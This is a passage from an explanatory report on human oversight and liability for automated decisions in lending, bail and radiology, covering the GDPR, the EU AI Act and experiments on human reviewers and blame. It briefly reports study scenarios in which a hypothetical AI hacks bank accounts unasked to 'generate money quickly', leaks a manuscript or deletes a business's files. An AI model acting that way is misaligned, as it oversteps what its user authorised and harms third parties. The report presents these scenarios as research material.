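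In the second version, the clerk reviews only borderline cases, say scores between 600 and 640, and the computer decides the rest. Article 22 concerns the decision about a particular person, even if a bank might reasonably describe the whole process as having human review. Someone with a score of 610 gets a human decision if the clerk examines her file properly, but the applicant with 560 does not, because nobody reads hers. This arrangement is also poor at catching large mistakes. The error lowered the second applicant's score by 130 points, putting it far below the range the clerk checks. If it had lowered her score by only 70 points, to 620, he would have read her file.

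In the third version, the clerk sees the full file and can overrule the score. This is probably a human decision if he has time to read the file and knows enough about the scores to doubt one. But if the bank penalises him for overruling scores, he may lack the authority the test requires.

| How the clerk works | The bank's refusal | The scoring company's 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the score | Solely automated, despite his signature | A decision in its own right |
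| Reviews only scores of 600 to 640 | Solely automated for this applicant | Probably a decision, since it settled her case |
| Reads the full file and can overrule | Human, if he really considers the file | Not a decision, unless the bank still refuses almost everyone with a low score |

The last two columns cover separate questions, so a clerk's careful review does not necessarily free the scoring company from Article 22. The clerk may consider each file and still give the score so much weight that it plays a determining role. The second version is also difficult because the CJEU looked at what banks usually did with low scores, and it is unclear how the court would treat a score that is decisive for most applicants but only one factor for those near the cut-off.

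### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 applies to decisions about people, however simple the software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the developer the "provider". In the loan case, the "deployer" is the bank, not the individual officer.

Article 14 requires the scoring company, as the provider, to design its system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. The provider can build some safeguards into the system, such as a warning when a score changes suddenly, and specify others for the deployer to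 carry out.

Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and tell the provider about serious problems. If the officer cannot question the score of 560 because the software shows him only a number, the provider has probably failed in its duty. The bank is at fault if the software shows him the main factors but the bank gives him only 96 seconds for each file.

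A bank can also hold both roles. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system or sells it under its own name. Under amendments of July 2026, the original developer must then give the bank technical documentation and tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails.

Neither article requires a human to make each decision. A bank could comply with both while a computer refuses most applicants, as long as trained staff watch the system and can step in. Article 22 would still apply to those refusals. The AI Act adds a duty on the developer to make oversight possible, which Article 22 lacks, but it does not require human decisions in any more cases than Article 22 does. Its penalties are fines, so an applicant who wants compensation has to rely on other law, such as the GDPR or negligence.

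### When the duties apply

These duties do not yet bind the scoring company or the bank. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a group of high-risk uses that includes credit assessment. The new date also applies to other uses, including employment, education and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

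Many scoring systems may be exempt for longer. If a system is already on the market before the duties start, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. This exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank's system has no such deadline. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to a scoring model that retrains itself every night, since its makers could argue that the constant changes in its scores are not changes in its design.

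Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the July amendments weakened this duty and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore requires the bank to help its officers learn about the scores, but not to ensure that the officer who decides is competent to question one.

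The July regulation amended the AI Act but left Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, unchanged. A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would rewrite Article 22, partly to make clear that a company may use the exceptions even when a human could have made the decision. This would help lenders, because an applicant can currently argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a clerk could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

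The member states' governments seemed to have doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament still had no position four days later. The Council and the Parliament must both approve a text before it can become law.

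### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's federal government has a rule closer to the Montreal Declaration, but it covers only the government's own decisions, not those of private banks. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system. The assessment gives the system one of four impact levels, ranging from minor, easily reversed effects to very serious, irreversible ones. The level determines which safeguards the department needs.

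Under the version of the directive that applied in 2024, systems at the two lower levels could make decisions without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, people had to intervene at specific points and make the final decision. Like the Montreal clause, the directive requires human decisions only for serious matters, but it replaces "life, quality of life, or reputation" with a graded assessment that a department must publish. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out proposed amendments that November.

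The directive also avoids a weakness in Article 22, which doesn't cover a European bank's own decision if the bank adds a genuine human reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers a system that supports a decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final choice. A federal department that used scores to recommend which farmers should receive loans would have to assess the scoring system no matter how carefully its officers read the files. It would therefore gain much less from adding a human reviewer in name only.

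The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser ones. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically without showing that a contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent allows it. They still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and they cannot rely on one new basis that the Act created. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

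A British bank that refuses a loan automatically must still tell the applicant about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. An EU bank must provide similar safeguards when it relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, so the practical difference for lending may be small. The difference is larger for companies that could not have used either exception.

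The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The clerk who accepts every score would not be meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the standard may become more precise, or weaker, without a new Act.

### The objection about token sign-off

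Critics object that laws of this kind reward companies for hiring people to approve whatever the computer recommends, and this incentive does exist. A European bank that seems to have a human decision-maker may avoid the prohibition in Article 22 and the duties that come with its exceptions, and a clerk who glances at each file costs less than one who reads it. The bank can also easily blame the clerk for a bad decision. How often reviewers catch a computer's errors is a separate, empirical question.

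McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, similarly argues that the AI Act requires a person with the power to override the system, while the systems around that person penalise anyone who uses that power. She also complains that nobody explains how companies should meet the requirement or who the person should be. She writes that some companies have laid off experienced staff and rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. She cites a report that several of the hundreds of contractors OpenAI pays to grade a model's answers were fired for having AI do the work. Hers is an opinion piece, not a survey, but the example shows that appointing a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that a human does the review.

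Courts can look beyond who signed off on a decision to how much the company relied on the computer. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU based its ruling on what banks did with low scores, not on SCHUFA's account of who decided. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown what these employees knew or how qualified they were, and it treated their part in the decisions as little more than symbolic. A company that hires token reviewers to avoid the rules on automated decisions therefore risks being subject to those rules anyway.

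This reply works only if there is good evidence of reliance. The Wiesbaden court found that low scores almost always led to refusals, but counting how often lenders agree with a score overstates their deference to it. Better evidence comes from cases where the file and the score conflict, like that of the applicant who scored 560. If officers approve a fair number of these applicants, they are using their own judgement, but if they refuse them all, the score probably determines the outcome. The time officers spend on each file and the reasons they record would also help a court tell the difference.

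Companies often do not keep such evidence. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that businesses tend to record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. Several firms may each hold part of the record, and a system may behave differently a few months after it was tested. From December 2027 the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer where other laws demand it. That minimum is much shorter than the more than five years between OQ's complaint and the CJEU's ruling.

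## Experiments on human reviewers: errors caught and blame received

A human who makes the final decision protects people like the loan applicant only if he catches some of the computer's mistakes without adding too many of his own. Experiments and court records suggest that most reviewers don't manage this, although a minority do better than the software. The responsibility principle also depends on how people decide which humans to blame after a mistake. Ordinary people are fairly good at ranking the parties by fault, but much less consistent about how large each party's share of the blame should be.

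### Discriminatory recommendations

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would stop a biased system from discriminating. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in summer 2023.

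Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had acted as the applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then made twelve choices between pairs of these applicants, deciding either whom to hire for the adding task or whom to lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

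One group of 460 professionals chose without help. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 used a "generic" system that took both into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair system removed this gender bias, but the generic one led them to discriminate against women and Italians. With the fair system, Germans still preferred Germans and Italians still preferred Italians.

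Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to follow it too readily. But a weak influence in the same direction across many decisions can still change who gets hired, so frequent overruling doesn't prove that reviewers correct a system's biases.

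The experiment used artificial jobs and small stakes. Its pay scheme also gave the professionals a reason to follow the discriminatory system, which predicted performance better in the researchers' checks (about 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the fair system). Real employers can create the same conflict between incentives and fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

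HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers found a similar effect with race. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and names and affiliations hinted at each candidate's race. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. Participants chose first without recommendations and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones, and their choices mirrored the bias.

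These experiments include choices made without a recommendation, so they can detect an influence that a bank's own files would not show. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that proving a reviewer's bias in court also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, that depends on a definition of fairness, and the developer and the reviewer may define fairness differently. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

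### Overruling sound recommendations

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured this among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest before the case ended. It then recommended release, with or without conditions, or detention. The judges made the final decision and often overruled the algorithm.

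A judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more defendants than its designers did, which is not an error of prediction. To set such differences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the share of the defendants she released who then missed court or were arrested, which the paper calls misconduct. M(algorithm) is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with those with the lowest scores. Suppose she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18 per cent of those 80 commit misconduct. If the rate among the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have been 16 per cent, Δ is 2 percentage points, and her judgement has made the outcome worse.

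Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released many defendants of the kind that strict judges detained. The researchers used the records of those released defendants to estimate the missing outcomes.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overruling it at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new violent offences.

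The successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the less successful ones, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The two groups had similar experience and politics, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

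Bail is an unusually clear test because the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A loan officer, by contrast, may properly consider things that a repayment score omits, such as whether an old debt resulted from an illness. Measuring the officer only by repayments could make a defensible exception look like a mistake.

In 2024, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Later results have varied more. The European professionals earned no more with AI than without it, but NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, found that recruiters and AI together produced lists of job candidates that were fairer to both sexes than either produced alone. The average in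 the older studies is therefore a poor guide to how well any particular arrangement will work.

### Fear of blame

Two further studies of bail judges suggest that the prospect of blame can make reviewers more deferential, although advocates of human responsibility might hope it would make them more careful.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, because those who followed it had an excuse if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not observe the judges' motives.

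Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra detentions did little for public safety. A loan officer who fears a reprimand for bad loans might similarly refuse everyone with a low score, including the applicant whose score of 560 was an error.

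### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism by saying that an official checks every result, which creates a false sense of security and lets both the agency and the vendor escape accountability.

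If others escape blame, the official is the obvious person left to take it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An example is a clerk who signs whatever a bank's computer recommends.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. A regulator could demand the same evidence from a private bank, which has no electorate. For example, it could plant wrong scores in a batch of files and count how many the officers catch.

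The experiments support Green's claim that review often fails, but they do not show that people are incapable of it, since one judge in ten improved on the algorithm. Green also objects to using reviewers as an excuse for bad systems, and his argument is compatible with keeping reviewers who demonstrably help. It conflicts with a literal reading of the Montreal Declaration's clause on final decisions, which requires a human whether or not the human improves the result. A supporter of the clause could reply that people have a right to have a human decide about them even if the decision is less accurate, which is a moral claim that these experiments cannot refute.

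### When review works

Defenders of oversight reply that it fails because organisations do it badly, and that it would work if reviewers had more training, time and authority, and if the cases they review were better chosen. The evidence for these remedies is uneven.

Giving reviewers more time has the most direct support. In the recruiting study, lists became fairer when recruiters deliberated more. Recruiters who went through the AI's suggestions before searching for more candidates themselves also went on to view, click on and contact a more balanced set of people. Few reviewers have this much time. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

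The argument for training is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. Angelova and colleagues think judges might improve if they were taught which facts outside the algorithm matter, such as a defendant's finances, but they did not test such training. The European professionals wanted guidance on when to overrule a recommendation and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends clear guidelines and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. It bases these recommendations on the experiment, which did not test them.

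A reviewer can correct a recommendation only if they have the authority to reject it. Every bail judge had full authority, but most used it badly. Giving a poor reviewer more freedom can lead to more mistakes.

Selective review would reserve human attention for the cases that need it. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Such cases are hard to identify, since the faulty score of 560 was nowhere near the bank's cut-off. Conflicts between the score and the rest of the file would be a better guide than closeness to the cut-off.

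An organisation could also select the reviewers. The results on bail suggest letting the best judges overrule the algorithm freely and restricting the rest, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits everyone. A bank would find this hard to copy because it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an officer who refuses good applicants leaves no record of his errors. The researchers overcame the same problem only because the court had assigned cases almost at random. A bank could likewise assign its files to officers at random and compare their results.

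### Fault that a machine cannot bear

When review fails and somebody is harmed, the opening clause of the responsibility principle allows only humans to be held responsible. Many people do not think this way at first. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in invented negligence cases. Each judged two of four cases involving generative AI. In one, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and faked her kidnapping. In the others, a man with kidney problems followed an AI-written diet plan, an AI system used by an editor leaked an author's manuscript, and another AI system deleted a business's files.

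The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors did this more often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

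The AI's share of the blame may not go to the company that deployed it, even though an employer answers for an employee in much the same way. Three jurors in the manuscript case, who had started from identical figures, illustrate other possible outcomes.

| How the juror reassigned the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with the AI at 15% | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| All of it to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
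| In proportion to the existing shares | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| More to the victim and user, less to the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Nguyen and colleagues call fault that moves to the victim or the user "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. Absolute leakage is L = a − Δ, where a is the AI's original share and Δ is the change in the company's share. In the last row of the table, the company's share fell by 10 points, so L = 15 − (−10) = 25 points. Proportional leakage is stricter. It counts only the fault that the victim and the user receive beyond what they would get if the three remaining shares were scaled up proportionally to total 100 per cent. Scaling would raise the company's share from 40 to 47 per cent. The juror in the last row gave it 30, so the proportional leakage is about 17 points.

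Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of these (73 per cent), to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of the 95 judgments for which it could be calculated (27 per cent).

The figures of 73 and 27 per cent differ because they were calculated against different views of the right answer. The higher figure is based on the assumption that the company should take on its AI system's whole share of the fault. The lower one follows the usual American practice when a party at fault cannot pay, which is to divide its share among the others in proportion to their own. The lower figure is safer to cite as evidence that jurors reassign fault oddly, but even it may be too high. The AI was removed from the list for every juror, so there was no comparison group that divided the fault twice with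 the AI still on it. Some of the measured effect may therefore be people giving slightly different answers the second time.

When blame shifts to the victim, the victim receives less compensation. If the harm in the manuscript case came to $100,000 and the law deducted the author's share of the blame, raising that share from 10 to 25 per cent would cut the author's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000. In a few American states, a victim who is at all to blame receives nothing.

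In the last part of the experiment, jurors learned rules of this kind and saw how each percentage would affect the payments. Some learned about joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole award from any one defendant at fault. Very few changed their verdicts to avoid a rule's effect. In 10 of 258 judgments (3.9 per cent), the juror moved a party's share across the legal threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) among jurors who had learned only rules without thresholds. Those who explained the change generally cited the facts of the case rather than the money.

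Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that handle generative AI carelessly. A victim could then collect damages from the company even if jurors had put most of the fault on a user with no money. The rule would not restore damages the victim lost because jurors had shifted some of the fault to the victim.

### How the user's blame changes

Jurors in the mock-jury cases always knew about the company behind the AI. Leaving the company out of the story can change how people judge the user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about Henry Brown, a fictional user who tells an AI system to "generate money quickly". In one version, the AI hacks into hundreds of bank accounts without being asked. In another, he explicitly orders the hacking.

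Separate groups read versions that also described the developer. In the version where Henry's request was innocent, the developer had failed to test the system's security properly. In the version where he ordered the crime, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less.

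| Average blame | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent request, no developer in the story | 50 | 74 | – |
| Innocent request, careless developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Criminal request, no developer in the story | 87 | 47 | – |
| Criminal request, reckless developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |

When Henry's request was innocent, adding the developer cut his blame by 13 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) and his perceived ability to foresee the harm by 17 points (about 0.6). Ratings of the AI did not change significantly. When Henry had ordered the crime, adding the developer made no real difference to his blame.

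The last result makes sense, because someone else's recklessness does not excuse an intentional crime. The fall in the innocent case is harder to defend. Henry's knowledge was the same when the developer had skipped its tests, and that version even added a reason to criticise him, since he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Participants apparently judged him by comparison with the developer, who looked much worse.

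Differences between the two experiments could account for part of the effect. Carro and Lagnado compared 56 people from one experiment with 78 from a later one, rather than randomly assigning people to hear about the developer. Only the earlier version mentioned that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a human acting on an AI's advice. They swapped the roles, so that the AI told Henry to hack the bank and he did it. Participants blamed Henry more than the AI in both roles. He got 87 points of blame and the AI 57 when he did the hacking, and he got 87 and the AI 47 when he gave the order. Participants seem to have thought that Henry, unlike the AI, could have refused, which matches the philosophers' condition that a person must have had control over what he did.

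### Punishment for following advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested how well the excuse "the computer told me to do it" works when punishment costs the punisher real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from another person or from the AI model GPT-4, recommending either the selfish or the generous option. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged their choices. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on each decision, and each point spent took 3 from the decision-maker.

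| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Recommended the selfish option | 4.34 |
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Recommended the generous option | 6.12 |

Following selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Both effects were small. Selfish advice explained roughly 2 per cent of the relevant variation in punishment and generous advice roughly 1 per cent, while the difference between selfish and generous choices explained about 20 per cent.

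The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Decision-makers who chose selfishly lost 4.33 points after selfish advice from an AI and 4.35 after the same advice from a human. When the judges divided responsibility between adviser and decision-maker on a 100-point scale, they gave a human adviser about 2 points more than an AI, but this did not affect how much they punished. However, the judges could not punish the adviser, and they saw only which option it had recommended, not its reasons. More persuasive advice might have done more to excuse a selfish choice.

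The results help explain why a reviewer might follow a recommendation he doubts. If a loan officer makes a bad decision on the system's advice, he can expect slightly less punishment than if he had made it alone, and noticeably less than if he had overruled good advice. Albright suspects that judges seek this sort of protection. The comparison is imperfect because the people in the experiment knowingly chose to be selfish, whereas an officer who follows a wrong score is usually trying to do his job.

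### What lay judgments can show

None of these experiments can settle who deserves blame, because a majority of jurors can be wrong about that, just as they can be wrong about who committed a crime. Carro and Lagnado say they aim to explain how people judge, not to prescribe how they should. A third of the mock jurors assigned fault to a machine, but this does not show that machines can be at fault. The jurors may have done so only because the form offered that option.

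Lay judgments are better evidence of what will happen in practice. Jurors decide many American negligence cases, and a company will take more care if it expects jurors to hold it responsible. The experiments can also expose inconsistent judgments. If Henry's blame falls by 13 points although his own knowledge has not changed, at least one of the two ratings is wrong, whichever theory of blame is correct.

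The mock jurors were much better at ranking the parties by fault than at dividing the fault precisely. Nguyen and colleagues compared the percentages of fault the jurors assigned with their answers to simple questions about whether each party helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Among parties who had unintentionally contributed to the harm, the one with more yes answers received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, not far above the 27 per cent expected from shuffling.

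In the loan case, jurors might well agree that the scoring company was more at fault than an officer who had no reason to doubt the score of 560. They would be less likely to agree on whether the officer's share of the fault should be 5 or 30 per cent, and damages in many American courts depend on that share.

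## Medical decisions: the doctor, the insurer and the diagnostic system

Like the loan officer, a doctor who reads a scan with help from an AI system receives a recommendation and can overrule it. But courts have far more experience judging doctors, and malpractice law is fairly clear in simple cases.

### Following or rejecting the AI's reading

In a hypothetical case, a man with a persistent cough has a chest scan. The scan shows a small shadow, which is an early cancer. An AI system labels the scan either "suspicious" or "clear". A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, sees the label, studies the images and decides whether the man needs more tests.

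Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent radiologist would have done in her place, and that her failure injured him. If the cancer was already incurable, his claim may fail even if she was careless, because an earlier diagnosis might not have helped.

| AI's label | Radiologist | Result | Who could be liable |
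|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" (right) | Follows it | Early treatment | Nobody, since there is no injury |
| "Suspicious" (right) | Rejects it | The cancer grows | The radiologist, if a competent colleague would have ordered tests |
| "Clear" (wrong) | Follows it | The cancer grows | The radiologist, on the same condition; possibly the hospital or developer |
| "Clear" (wrong) | Rejects it | Early treatment | Nobody, since there is no injury |

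A hospital that employs the radiologist is normally liable for her negligence too. It may also have been negligent itself, for example if it never checked that the system worked with its scanners. A product liability claim against the developer is harder because the patient would have to prove a defect. One missed cancer is weak evidence of a defect, since a system that catches 95 cancers in every 100 will miss five even when it is working as designed.

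The system can also raise false alarms. Suppose a healthy man has a biopsy because of one, and the needle punctures his lung. The radiologist is liable only if a competent colleague would not have ordered the biopsy.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the best-known legal analysis of these cases. It also considers whether the AI recommends standard or unusual care, which gives eight combinations. The patient is injured in four of them, but the doctor is liable in only two: when she rejects a correct recommendation for standard care, and when she follows a wrong recommendation for unusual care. In the other two, she is not liable because she gave standard care. If the shadow was so faint that most radiologists would have dismissed it, she is not liable for dismissing it, even though the AI was right.

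Under current law, whether the doctor did what other doctors do matters more than whether the AI was right. Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI* concludes from the 2019 article that the safest use of AI is to confirm existing practice. This gives doctors a reason to ignore AI when it could improve on what they already do.

But the standard of care can change. Price and colleagues expected that AI might eventually become part of it, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. They also thought courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice, HealthExec reported.

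*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) partly supports this prediction. In its experiment, about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. They judged doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. But when the AI had advised unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice had no similar advantage. Lay people therefore seem to excuse doctors for following unusual advice more readily than the traditional rule does.

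### Errors that nobody can foresee

Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that AI tools that make recommendations to people, rather than robots that act alone, would leave more injured people without compensation even if they reduced the number of injuries.

Negligence law holds someone liable only for harm that more care could have prevented. A doctor can prevent harm from a bad recommendation only if she can recognise that it may be bad. But hospitals buy many diagnostic tools because they detect patterns that people cannot. When such a tool disagrees with a radiologist, it may have made a mistake or found something she missed, and she often cannot tell which. The developer may not know either, if the system has learnt its own rules from millions of images. Selbst calls the resulting harm "functionally unforeseeable". Some recommendations will predictably be wrong, but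 nobody can tell beforehand which ones, so nobody has been careless.

The argument applies much better to some tools than to others. If the AI circles the shadow, the radiologist can look at that spot and form her own view. If it instead gives the patient a 7 per cent chance of developing lung cancer within five years, based on a scan that looks normal to every expert, the radiologist can't check that estimate by looking at the scan.

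Negligence law usually adapts to new technology as courts learn what careful use looks like. Selbst doubts this will happen quickly with AI, because companies keep their systems secret, the systems change fast, and their performance depends on where people use them. He doesn't want to make the manufacturer liable for everything, since doctors could then escape their duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". He thinks legislators should at least require systems to be interpretable and transparent, and may need to find some other way to compensate patients.

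One objection is that a doctor can be negligent without foreseeing the particular mistake. If she knows that a system often misses small tumours near the heart, she can be careless for not looking there herself. Published error rates would therefore make more errors foreseeable, which strengthens Selbst's case for transparency. But they would not help a patient whose cancer the system missed, if it nearly always detects cancers of that kind.

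In *Who should we hold responsible when AI goes wrong?*, the bioethicist Muralidharan (2023) is more willing to hold users responsible. He argues that programmers are rarely to blame for a malfunction, because they cannot anticipate everything a diagnosis might depend on. Responsibility therefore falls on the users, who must make the final decision. He adds that this would be pointless if they merely approved what the AI recommended or had no means of judging its advice, so he rules out "black-box" systems. His position is consistent but very demanding, because many systems that read scans are black boxes. A hospital that followed his advice would have to give them up even if they found cancers that its radiologists missed.

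### How jurors judge radiologists

Few courts have ruled on medical AI, so the best evidence about verdicts comes from experiments. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,334 American adults, acting as mock jurors, to read one of five versions of a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One version did not mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some jurors also learned the AI's error rates.

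In the brain-bleed case, 56.3 per cent of jurors held the radiologist liable when the story included no AI, 50.0 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 per cent when the AI had found it.

Blaming a radiologist more for missing an abnormality that an AI flagged is partly justified. A warning gives her a reason to look again, and ignoring it can be careless. But a warning is a weaker reason if the AI often raises false alarms. If half of its warnings are false, a good radiologist will reject many of them. Jurors know that the warning in their case was correct, and may forget that the radiologist didn't know this when she rejected it. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, learning the AI's error rates made jurors less severe towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. A defence lawyer would therefore want to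 tell the jury how often the AI raises false alarms.

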